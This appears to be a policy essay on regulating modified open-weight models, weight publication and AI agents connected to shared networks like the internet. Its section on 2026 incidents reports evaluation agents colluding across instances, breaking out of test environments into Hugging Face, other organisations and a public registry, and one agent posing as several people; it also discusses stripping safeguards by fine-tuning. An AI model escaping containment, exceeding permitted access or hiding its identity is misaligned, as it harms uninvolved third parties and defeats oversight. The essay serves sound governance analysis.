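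A rule that binds only the first developer protects third parties only from the version that developer tested. Suppose a developer proves that its model refuses every request for help attacking a hospital, and someone else then removes the refusals. The developer has fully complied with the law, but attackers can still get help from the modified model.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can try to anticipate how others might modify it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 and fine-tuned it for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. The company concluded that gpt-oss wasn't "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, and published it. Other people have since posted hundreds of versions without the safeguards. OpenAI's test was much more informative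 than testing only the original model, but it could cover only the techniques the company thought of.

There is much less evidence of actual harm. Williams and colleagues found verified cases "surprisingly scarce", partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the damage. They think modified image models probably produced some of the fake pornography and disinformation reported in the press. The case for regulating modifiers to prevent attacks on hospitals or power grids depends on what modified models can do in tests.

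### Duties for the person who modifies

Williams and colleagues consider three responses. A legislature could impose duties on downstream developers, require the first developer to guard against dangerous modifications, or rely on voluntary guidance and tort law.

Duties on the first developer work best when customers fine-tune a model through the developer's own service, where the developer can check who they are, limit what they train, and monitor the results. Most of these measures are impractical once the weights are public. These duties can also have bad side effects, since a developer might forbid all modifications to protect itself, or store its customers' conversations for long periods. A company could also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do.

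Direct duties would apply to whoever modified the model, but a great many people modify models. The Hugging Face website reportedly hosted over 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using a Microsoft service that allows modifications rose from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. Small firms might leave the market because of the cost of compliance, or ignore the rules because they don't expect anyone to check. Some also know too little about the underlying model to test their own version properly.

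The paper therefore recommends starting with voluntary guidance and duties on the first developer, while governments watch for harm from modified models. If direct duties on downstream developers prove necessary, they would apply only if the original model was already regulated. The downstream developer must also have knowingly and significantly altered the model's safeguards, or have some other reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk. Developers who met these conditions would have to register and show either that the change didn't raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that they had dealt with the risk, for example by confining the model to a restricted environment.

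This proposal gives a sensible result in case C. The researcher would have to register because they removed the safeguards on purpose, but they could meet the other duty by keeping the machine offline. Registration would take little time, like signing Mill's poison register. A criminal wouldn't register, and a firm that weakened a model's refusals by accident wouldn't be covered unless it had reason to suspect a problem. The duty would mainly help officials deal with companies they can already identify.

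### The EU's one-third test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a modifier a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same figure and notes that the guidelines aren't legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority.

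If the modifier doesn't know how much computation the original took and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure.

| Original model | Computation used for the test | Modification must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a model with a known figure | 3 × 10^25 operations | 10^25 |
| Unknown figure, model with systemic risk | 10^25 | About 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Unknown figure, other general-purpose model | 10^23 | About 3.3 × 10^22 |

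Fine-tuning the model in the first row with 1 per cent of its original training computation takes 3 × 10^23 operations. That is about 3 per cent of the criterion's amount, so the run falls below the criterion even if it removes all of the model's refusals. Someone who only gives the model new tools uses no training computation.

The European Commission's method of estimating training computation helps explain the gap. It treats computation as roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of weights unchanged, so a modifier in effect meets the test only by using more than a third as many examples as the original developer. If the original training used 15 trillion fragments of text, the modifier would need more than 5 trillion, far more than it takes to teach a model to stop refusing requests.

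The Commission's broader wording could still cover a small change, since removing a model's refusals may well significantly change its systemic risk. But according to the FAQ, developers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach that threshold. It calls the criterion forward-looking and says its approach may change.

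A modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risk. None of these duties would apply to the researcher in case C, because a modifier counts as a provider only if they also place the model on the market.

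It isn't clear who is responsible for a smaller change. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, infers from the guidelines that the original provider remains responsible for compliance unless the modifier markets the model under its own name or trademark. But Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the original provider generally can't be liable for risks that arise solely from how someone else applies the model, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or warnings. If both are right, there may be no company with a clear regulatory duty to prevent the resulting harm. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* also lists fine-tuning among the areas where the EU rules may leave loopholes.

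Hacker and Holweg would combine a computing threshold with a check of whether the change creates or increases a risk. This would cover case C much better than a computing threshold alone if the researcher put the model on the market. They also suggest keeping a copy of the original model so that investigators can test both versions on the same input. If only the modified version produces something harmful, the modification probably caused it. This comparison is useful for most errors but unfair when safeguards have been removed, because it would always point to the modifier, even if the first developer knew how easily they could be removed.

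### Weights that nobody can recall

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which studies the risks of AI more capable than humans, argued in a submission to the US government that developers should publish weights only if they can be confident that this won't cause significant harm. MIRI didn't think the models of the time could cause catastrophic harm. Its main concern was that publication is irreversible, and people may find new ways to prompt or fine-tune a model years later. A model that was harmless when its developer tested it may therefore become dangerous.

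Irreversibility strengthens the case for waiting, even if the dangers are otherwise the same. Suppose that publishing a model now instead of in six months would bring $50 million in benefits. If the model is dangerous, criminals will use it to do $1 billion in damage, but six months of testing would reveal the danger in time. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5 per cent. If the developer instead offered the model only through its own service, and could shut it down after the first $100 million in damage, waiting would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 50 per cent.

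The argument depends on learning something during the delay. If testing would reveal the danger only half the time, the 5 per cent figure rises to 10 per cent. If testing would reveal nothing, a delay only postpones both the harm and the benefits. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to require tests before publication, but a weak reason to ban it permanently. Delay can also lead to deaths if hospitals have to wait for a useful model.

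Published weights can become less dangerous with time, because old copies are less useful to attackers once defenders have repaired the software flaws that the model can find. But nobody can rely on this in advance, and defenders can't repair human biology the way they repair software.

Developers can also lose control of weights without choosing to publish them. MIRI cites Meta's LLaMA-1 and a model by the French company Mistral, both of which leaked. A rule on publication therefore does little unless developers must also store unpublished weights securely. MIRI mentions research on models that run only on particular chips or resist fine-tuning for certain tasks. If these methods worked reliably, developers would give up less control over a model by publishing its weights.

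### When a stranger does the harm

Publishing a model's weights hurts nobody directly. If a criminal then uses the model to shut down a hospital, the publisher can say that the criminal chose to do it.

This reply has support in law. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explained that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the chain of causation. If I leave a box of matches on a café table and a stranger uses them to burn the café down, the stranger caused the fire and I didn't. This principle holds people responsible for their own choices and spares others the need to guard against every crime their actions might make easier.

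But there are exceptions. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The court held the decorator liable, although the thief had acted freely, because theft was the very thing the decorator should have guarded against. American courts often reason the same way when someone's conduct was careless because a crime was likely.

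A stranger's wrongful act therefore doesn't relieve a publisher of a duty to prevent such acts, but it doesn't create that duty either. The decorator was working for the owner of the house, whereas someone who publishes a model usually has no relationship with the hospital that a criminal later attacks. A court might be reluctant to find a duty to so many strangers, but a legislature can create one by statute.

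Whether publishers of model weights should have a legal duty to prevent misuse depends partly on how predictable the misuse is. Özcan and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed are already available on Hugging Face, so a publisher can expect the same to happen to its own model. But predictability alone doesn't justify a duty. Knife manufacturers can be certain that someone will commit a murder with one of their knives, and we still let them sell knives, because a murderer could easily find another weapon and almost all buyers want a knife for cooking. The case for a duty is much stronger if a model gives attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere and the publisher could have discovered this with a reasonable test.

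A duty to test also doesn't require treating the publisher as an accomplice. The publisher is penalized for skipping the test, whether or not an attack happens, so the criminal may still deserve all the punishment for the attack.

In case D, the details of publication matter too. A researcher who obtained the weights under a licence and posts them breaks a promise that may have protected other people. If the same weights had already been online for a month, posting another copy would add very little danger. And if a downloaded agent breaks into a hospital's network without being told to, the publisher cannot blame a criminal, although the agent's owner may have been careless.

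### Twenty groups and one release

Even if every developer is honest and careful, one of them may make a mistake. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg argue that if any member of a group can take an action alone, whoever does so is likely to be the member who most overestimates its value.

Suppose that 20 groups have equally capable models, that publishing any of them would do more harm than good, and that each group has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64 per cent. To bring that chance down to 5 per cent, each group's chance of error would have to be about 1 in 390.

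This calculation assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same flawed test, they will tend to be right or wrong together. If they always reached the same conclusion, the chance of publication would be only 5 per cent. Real developers are probably somewhere in between, since they read the same research but have different staff and test different models. They also have commercial reasons to publish, so they may tend to err towards optimism.

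Giving every group a veto would create the opposite problem. If publication would do more good than harm, and each of the 20 groups has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one blocks it. A law requiring approval from many separate agencies could have this effect.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this situation should defer to the group, for instance by sharing their evidence or holding a vote. If the 20 groups voted and their errors were independent, the chance of a majority wrongly favouring publication would be less than one in a billion. The true chance is certainly much higher, because the groups share evidence and assumptions, but a joint decision would still be safer than letting the most optimistic group decide.

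AI developers currently have no such arrangement. Özcan and colleagues point out that each developer decides for itself whether to publish, without a shared standard. Within weeks of OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable safety evaluations. They may have tested their models privately, but outsiders can't tell.

A national law solves only part of this problem. If a law covered eight of the 20 groups and prevented all their mistakes, there would still be a 46 per cent chance of at least one wrongful publication among the other 12.

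### What openness is worth

Publishing a model's weights also benefits people who never agreed to the risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), an American civil liberties group, compares open-weight models with open-source software, which anyone may use and change. One industry report found open-source components in 96 per cent of the software it examined. According to a Harvard Business School analysis, firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source programs didn't exist.

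CDT admits that open models may not bring all the benefits of open-source software. An important difference is that when volunteers repair a flaw in an open-source program, most users install the new version because it protects them, but someone who wants a model for an attack has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

But open-weight models also have advantages. Firms told CDT that frequent changes to closed models and their terms of use make it hard to maintain a stable product. A company with its own copy of a model can keep using it. Outside researchers can examine the weights for dangerous behaviour, which MIRI considered an important reason to make the models of 2024 more open. Openness also spreads control over AI among more people.

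Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* reports that when Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, it had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. Safeguards meant to protect third parties had made the leading American models less useful to a victim. This doesn't show that every powerful model should be open, since developers could have given Hugging Face special access in advance. But developers can't identify every future victim, and a small hospital could use an open model without needing their approval.

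### Does a restriction only buy time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think restrictions can't keep powerful models out of the wrong hands. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2023, they objected to that year's proposals to license frontier developers. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the law, and that finding them would require more and more surveillance as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023, would cost less than $1 million to train. They thought a licensing law would "at most" buy a few years and would leave AI in the hands of a few companies.

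The objection is less convincing against a rule on publication than against a rule on training. A company that publishes a model under its own name is easy to find and usually wants the public to know about the model. Anonymous leaks are harder to punish. The objection is strongest against a ban on private modification (case C), which officials could enforce only by searching people's computers. A rule that applies when someone sells, hosts or publishes the modified model would be much easier to enforce.

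Narayanan and Kapoor now seem to have overestimated how much time a restriction might gain. In 2024, MIRI estimated that open models were about two years behind closed ones, based on a single comparison between GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model. In 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the lag at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The methods differ, so the size of the change is uncertain, but a lag of a few years is no longer realistic.

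These estimates measure how quickly open models catch up while most countries allow publication, not how much delay a law would add. A worldwide restriction could lengthen the lag until training became cheap enough for criminals or small groups. A restriction in one country would delay access only until somebody elsewhere published an equally capable model.

That could be no time at all for the United States. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese models as the global default for developers who want open weights. If a Chinese company has already published an equally capable model, forbidding an American company to publish its own does almost nothing to protect the hospital. An American restriction would be useful mainly for models that are clearly ahead of every open model in a dangerous ability.

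### What a few months are worth

A delay of four to seven months has some value even if attackers eventually get the model. If they would use it to do $3 billion in damage a year, a four-month delay would prevent about $1 billion of it. Any benefits that honest users lose during those months reduce the delay's value.

The delay is more useful if defenders repair flaws quickly. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and defenders with early access repair 10 per cent of the remaining flaws each month. After four months, 656 flaws are left, and after seven months, 478. If they repair 30 per cent a month, 240 are left after four months and 82 after seven. The hospital benefits only after it installs the repairs, which can take a long time if its equipment is old or can't be switched off.

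A delay of a few months would do much less to reduce the danger from biological weapons, because governments could hardly develop a vaccine, build up stocks and train hospital staff in that time. Supporters of a restriction would have to show that it could keep the model from attackers for much longer, or that some quick precaution would help.

For cyberattacks, defenders can get a new head start with every generation of models. If they always get new models four months before attackers, they may stay ahead permanently, even though no single model stays secret for long. This requires giving access to enough defenders, including ones like Hugging Face that don't yet know they will soon need it.

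A fixed waiting period would be easier to justify than a permanent ban on publication. Independent testers could use the time to try to remove the model's safeguards, while defenders used the model to repair software. The Manhattan Institute proposes something similar. American developers want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers who declined the exemption could still publish without an evaluation, so protecting third parties would require making evaluation compulsory for every model with sufficiently dangerous abilities.

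## Environments that many share and nobody fully controls

Rules on publication affect who gets a model and when, but not what people connect it to afterwards. In case B, the researcher gives a model tools and an internet connection, and its output can then change things on strangers' computers. The case for a law depends partly on where he connects it. A company that owns a whole network can set its own conditions for using it, so the state has little reason to add more, but nobody owns the whole internet.

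### Four features

A shared environment with limited control has four features:

- open entry: people and programs can join without anyone examining them first
- partial visibility: nobody can see everything that happens
- effects that spread: an act can reach people who have had no dealings with whoever did it
- no practical exit: the people exposed could leave only at a price that few would pay

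Each feature removes a protection people usually have against risks that others create. If entry is open, no owner turns dangerous visitors away. If much of what happens is invisible, victims may not notice a danger or be able to prove who caused their loss. If effects spread, choosing business partners carefully gives little protection. And if people can't leave, their staying doesn't show consent, as Hume argued with his example of a man carried aboard a ship while asleep.

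| Environment | Open entry? | Partly invisible? | Do effects spread? | Hard to leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The internet | Yes | Yes | Yes, worldwide | Yes, for most institutions |
| Public software registry | Yes | Uploads no, installations yes | Yes, to everyone who installs the code | Yes, for most software firms |
| University computing cluster | No | Partly | Mainly among its users | For some users |
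| Private laboratory network | No | No, if staff keep and read the logs | Only within the laboratory | No |

Every machine on the internet has an owner, so control of the internet is split among millions of people and organizations. A hospital could disconnect, but it would lose contact with its suppliers, outside laboratories and insurers, and its patients have no say in the decision.

A software registry is a public library of ready-made code. Programmers publish packages there, and other people's computers download and install them, often automatically. The operator can delete a package from the registry, but not from computers that have already installed it. A hospital may depend on hundreds of packages without knowing it, because its suppliers' programs contain them.

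A university cluster is a group of powerful machines that researchers share. It doesn't meet the definition because its managers issue the accounts and can close them. Users may still damage one another's files, and a doctoral student can't easily leave halfway through a thesis. But if the cluster allows outgoing connections, an agent on it can reach the internet, and the managers' control over who gets an account doesn't protect people outside it.

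A private laboratory network should have none of the four features, because one organisation decides who uses it and can switch it off. Case A is the simplest version, with one machine and one user.

The definition covers settings where many activities are harmless, such as children posting drawings on the internet, so a rule still needs evidence that a system can do serious harm there. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the "directness of impact" of some AI systems, meaning the degree to which they affect the world without a person in between. They warned that systems which act directly, pursue goals, plan far ahead and choose their own methods could harm people whom nobody had considered, and they insisted that humans remain responsible for such harm. By 2026, there were cases to examine.

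### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and obtained limited private data. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI, though the company says its customers' data was unaffected.

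Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, and they didn't check the company's own report. Their counts are therefore incomplete, but they are better evidence than a company's word alone.

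OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a model got into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. At one organisation, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, the model put a malicious package on a public software registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that had nothing to do with the test. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

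Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, staff ran hacking tests 122 times with seven models and later found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

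The reports give very different rates. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten in 122 are about one in 12. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of AISI's ten, and AISI tested it in 43 runs. The rates are only loosely comparable because Anthropic counted successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access, with the developers' misuse filters off, and some of its task descriptions wrongly implied there was no permitted solution. The reports therefore don't fill the gap in accident statistics for AI agents. The same model may be much more dangerous in one set-up than in another, which is a reason for rules about set-ups.

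None of the people affected had agreed to this. Hugging Face hadn't volunteered as a practice target, and the security company didn't know that Anthropic was running a test. They couldn't have asked for better precautions because they didn't know they had a reason to.

The operators were two leading AI developers and AISI, a government institute that specialises in testing dangerous models. Any licensing scheme would probably have approved all three. Yet *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. AISI admits it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

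Expertise is still useful. These three organisations looked for incidents and published what they found, whereas a careless operator might never look. Nobody knows how many incidents careless operators have had. But the reports establish that approving the operator isn't enough, and that a good operator's precautions can become outdated within a year.

They also complicate the definition. OpenAI's research network was private, but its agents left their first message for one another on 12 May, and a security alert exposed the wider activity only on 19 July. Anthropic told its model that there was no internet access and believed this was true, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left a connection open. A law on connected agents should therefore depend on what a system can actually reach, because a law that relied on the operator's description of the network would miss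 the most serious mistakes.

### One-sided and mutual risks

Most people who share a road or a network endanger one another a little. The American legal scholar George Fletcher argues in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that fairness depends on whether they do so equally, and that an injured person is entitled to compensation if the risk that harmed them was greater and of a different order than any they imposed in return.

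Two pilots in the same airspace each risk a collision with the other, so neither owes the other anything unless one of them flies or maintains a plane carelessly. A family in a house below does nothing to endanger the planes, so if one crashes into its roof, the plane's owner should pay even if nobody was careless. Neighbours with ordinary pets likewise impose similar risks on one another, but a neighbour with a wild animal imposes a greater one.

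The principle behind these examples is that everyone has a right to the most security compatible with the same security for everyone else. People must put up with the ordinary risks of living together, but can claim damages if someone adds an extra risk and it injures them. An operator may have an excuse, such as not knowing about a danger he couldn't have been expected to discover. When blasting frightened mother mink on a Utah farm into killing 230 of their young, the court excused the blasting company because nobody would have anticipated it. After the summer of 2026, someone who runs a powerful agent online will find it harder to claim such ignorance.

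Case B usually involves a one-sided risk. The researcher's agent might damage the hospital's records, while the hospital's computers pose no comparable danger to him. Under Fletcher's test, he should pay for the damage even if he took reasonable care.

But if the hospital starts running equally powerful agents, the risk becomes more mutual and its claim gets weaker, even though both sides may be in more danger than before. This is because reciprocity only tests whether people impose equal risks on each other. Fletcher also says that a violation of equal security doesn't by itself justify an injunction or a criminal penalty, since society may need some people to bear more risk than others. His argument supports compulsory insurance well, but a licence or a ban needs another basis.

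Hurd (2003) argues in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* that the whole theory fails. To decide whether a pit bull creates a one-sided risk, a judge would have to add up everything dangerous that the neighbour owns, including a tractor that could roll and a pond that could flood. Hurd also sees no principled way to sort risks into kinds, since a wildcat leaping from a wall, a heavy safe hanging over the pavement and a golfer all create "risks from above". And if an unequal risk is itself the wrong, people should pay for it whether or not anyone gets hurt. Hurd rejects that result because she thinks people are wronged only if they are harmed.

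Her first two objections are serious for a judge who has to compare two neighbours' entire lives, but they matter less to a legislature, which can single out one unusual activity, such as running powerful agents with access to strangers' computers, without ranking every other danger. Her last objection, that on Fletcher's logic people should be "taxed for risks, not sued for harms", is helpful. She intends it as a criticism of his account of tort law, but as public policy it is close to compulsory insurance with a premium that rises with how much an agent can access.

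Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, argues instead that two considerations override reciprocity: who could have prevented the danger and who gains from it. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, likewise emphasises dividing the burdens and benefits of risky activities fairly.

Those tests also count against a hospital that ignores known flaws. It could have avoided part of the risk, since AISI says that ordinary security measures are still the most effective response to incidents like AISI's own. But the researcher can restrict one agent far more easily than every hospital can prepare for every agent. He also gets most of the benefit from his project, unless he is looking for flaws that the hospital needs repaired.

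### Four legal models

Roads are the most familiar example of lawmakers dealing with shared and escaping dangers. Drivers must pass a test and have number plates and insurance, and everyone on the road must follow rules of conduct. But in Britain, nobody needs a licence to drive on land that the public can't enter, which is a good precedent for leaving case A alone and making rules for case B.

The comparison with driving fails because AI agents are harder to control than cars. A public authority can close a road, and the police can see a dangerous car and stop it. A car is in one place at a time, and its driver will probably get hurt in a crash. A researcher can leave a hundred agents running unattended, and they can reach computers in countries where the police don't know who he is. An examiner also can't learn much from a driving test about how someone will supervise a system that decides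 for itself how to do a task.

The English case of *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868, provides a rule for dangers that escape. Rylands built a reservoir, and the water broke through an old shaft and flooded Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands hadn't been careless himself. His engineers and contractors had, but they were independent, so the law didn't hold him responsible for their mistakes. He still had to pay because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it got out.

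This fits Anthropic's tests surprisingly well. The open connection resulted from a misunderstanding between the company and its contractor, and an outside victim shouldn't have to work out which of them was at fault. But later English courts tied the rule closely to land. A claimant can't use it to recover for personal injury, so it wouldn't help a patient, and a stranger's malicious act is generally a defence. The owner of the water can also identify the people downhill from it, whereas an agent may reach anyone. Like other liability rules, this one compensates victims only after the damage, and only if they can find somebody able to pay.

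The EU's rules on genetically modified organisms start before release into the environment. One directive covers contained use of modified micro-organisms, such as work in a sealed laboratory. Operators sort their work into four risk classes. For the lowest class, they can begin once they have notified the authorities about the premises, while the two highest classes need prior consent. A separate directive requires a risk assessment and consent for any deliberate release into the environment, even a field trial. Containment should then decrease step by step, as evidence from each stage shows that the next is safe.

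A similar law for AI would leave an offline model in the lightest class and become stricter as an agent's reach grew. It would regulate the step from case A to case B directly, which current AI laws don't do. But an agent can search for a gap in its containment, as OpenAI's agents did, while a microbe can escape only by chance. Officials also know far more about common microbes than about new models. The analogy is too pessimistic in one respect, because a researcher can usually switch off his own agent, but nobody can recall a released organism. Deliberately releasing an organism is more like publishing a model's weights.

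The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who manage a shared resource without a private owner or direct state control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a 1517 rule barred villagers from sending more cows to the common pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined violators and kept half of each fine. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements had clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions, and users who could help change the rules. They also had monitors who answered to the users, penalties that started small, cheap ways to settle disputes, and freedom from outside interference. Large systems had several layers of organisation.

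These principles would work well for a university cluster, where the users know one another and all suffer if the machines fail, but they don't transfer to the internet as a whole. Ostrom's cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people within one country, who depended heavily on the resource. A criminal doesn't depend on the hospital's network, and the patients have no say in the rules for using it. Her point about layers is still useful, because the internet contains many registries, clusters and hosting companies that have boundaries and managers.

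### Which grounds support which rules

None of the four models can be copied unchanged, but each has parts that suit case B. How far each rule should go depends partly on the reason for it.

| Rule | Ground that best supports it | What it could do in case B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Preventing serious harm to others | Tell officials who runs powerful connected agents | Criminals won't register |
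| Identification of agents | Victims' claim to compensation | Link an agent's acts to an operator | Agents can use false identities |
| Containment before connection | Risk to people who haven't consented | Reduce the number of outsiders exposed | Operators may be wrong about what is closed |
| Entry conditions | The host's right to protect its users | Keep unsafe agents out of a registry or cluster | They need someone who controls entry |
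| Incident reporting | Outsiders' inability to see the danger | Warn victims and other operators | Operators must notice the incident first |
| Insurance | One-sided risk | Pay for damage that money can repair | Insurers have little data on which to base prices |

Containment has the best support, because it protects outsiders before anything goes wrong and doesn't require officials to decide who deserves a licence. The researcher would first run his agent on a closed network and check from inside what it could reach. He would then give it access to a short list of destinations, extend the list only if the agent stayed within its task, and set an alarm that stopped the agent if it tried to go beyond the list.

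The developers' conclusions suggest this is practical. Anthropic says that checking every possible route to the internet beforehand, and watching the tests as they ran, would have helped expose the problem sooner. OpenAI has promised more isolated test environments and less internet access. AISI already had detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its hacking tests, along with live monitoring. Since a government institute could afford these controls in its other evaluations, it is hard to argue that they are too expensive for testing a powerful agent.

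Containment makes safety tests less realistic. AISI allowed internet access because human attackers have it, and a test on a sealed network could underestimate what a model can do. A law could allow wider access for such work if the tester records a specific reason and watches the run live. A researcher who just finds it inconvenient to be limited to a list of destinations has a much weaker case for wider access.

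Identification would let websites recognise and block agents, and a victim could trace an agent to whoever ran it. Honest operators would identify their agents, but one agent in the tests in Britain posed as several different people. So identification is more useful for sorting out accidents than for catching agents that conceal what they do.

Reporting is similarly limited because operators can't report what they haven't noticed. It is still valuable because the victims may know even less, as Anthropic discovered when it called them. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model worked together and what in its training caused the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, so it suggests narrower inquiries to establish basic facts sooner. A sensible reporting duty would also have two stages,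 with a short warning within days and an explanation later. The reporting duties in California and Illinois apply to frontier developers, so the researcher in case B currently doesn't have to give anyone even the short warning.

Registration is the weakest of the six on its own, because a list of operators doesn't make any of their agents safer. Registration becomes worthwhile if officials use the list to send warnings about new dangers or to check that operators have insurance.

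### What a host may demand and what a state may demand

If a doctoral student wants to run an agent on her university's cluster, the managers can ask her to take a short course, let them read the agent's logs and use only certain connections. They can also refuse because agents use too much electricity. She accepted the cluster's terms when she opened her account, and she can usually rent computing power elsewhere.

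A state has no such agreement with the people it governs, and they can't easily move to another state. It has to show that its rule prevents serious harm to others and that no milder rule would work. Saving electricity on someone else's machines doesn't justify a state's rule. The state should also publish its rules in advance and let people appeal, though the student might not expect either from the managers of a small cluster.

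Some hosts fall in between. A programmer who can't publish in the main registry for her programming language may lose almost all her users. A registry with that much influence should give reasons for excluding people and review its mistakes, even though it is private.

Hosts' own interests also lead them to monitor incoming traffic more closely than outgoing traffic. The managers of a cluster have strong reason to stop users from damaging it, but they lose little if a student's agent attacks a hospital abroad. A state can correct this by requiring large hosts to control outgoing connections from powerful agents, while letting them set their other rules themselves.

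### Rules that some people will ignore

An organisation that controls an environment can protect the people in it, so a law adds little. Outsiders need protection most when nobody has control, but officials then can't see who is breaking the law or reach all the offenders. A critic could therefore argue that public rules are unnecessary where one organisation has control and useless where nobody does.

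A containment rule can reduce accidents even if some people ignore it. Suppose 1,000 people run connected agents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing a serious accident, so there is one accident a year on average. If 800 of them obey a rule that cuts their risk by 90 per cent, the average falls to 0.28 accidents a year.

Suppose that the 200 who ignore the rule are ten times as dangerous as everyone else. Without the rule there would be 2.8 accidents a year, and with it there are 2.08. Most of the danger remains, but the rule still prevents 0.72 accidents a year. If obeying it costs each of the other 800 people $5,000 a year, or $4 million in total, the rule is worth having as long as the average accident does more than about $5.6 million in damage, however dangerous the rule-breakers are.

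A burdensome rule for hosted models could lead some honest users to run an open-weight model at home instead, where no provider would notice a problem. This is a reason to keep the burden small and to apply the same duty to anyone who connects an equally powerful agent, wherever it runs.

Officials also don't need to watch every operator, because an agent that damages a hospital from outside has to run on a computer somewhere and pass through services that other people manage. The registry in Anthropic's incident removed the malicious package automatically, and the code-sharing website GitHub helped AISI remove what its agent had left behind. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware avoids the AI provider and the hosting company, but still needs a network connection and usually an account at the services the agent visits.

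Checks at several of these points can stop more dangerous agents than a single check. If dangerous agents have to pass three independent checks and each stops half of them, only one in eight gets through. Real checks aren't fully independent, because an agent that can hide from one may well be able to hide from the others. They can also be too slow, as when 15 systems ran the package during the one hour it was online.

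A rule can also lead people to take care by assuring them that others will too. Suppose two firms sell similar agents, and limiting what its agents can reach costs each firm $1 million a year. If both do it, customers learn to trust such agents and each firm earns an extra $3 million before that cost. If only one does, the other's accidents drive customers away from both, and the careful firm gets no return on its $1 million. Each firm can therefore expect to profit from limiting its agents if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in three. A law with regular audits could make each firm confident enough in the other that both comply willingly, even if inspectors caught few offenders.

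Assurance isn't enough if a firm can earn more by cheating. Suppose a careless firm would make $2 million by complying but could make $4 million by taking customers from a careful rival. Only an expected penalty of more than $2 million would change its decision. Assurance also doesn't influence somebody who wants to attack the hospital.

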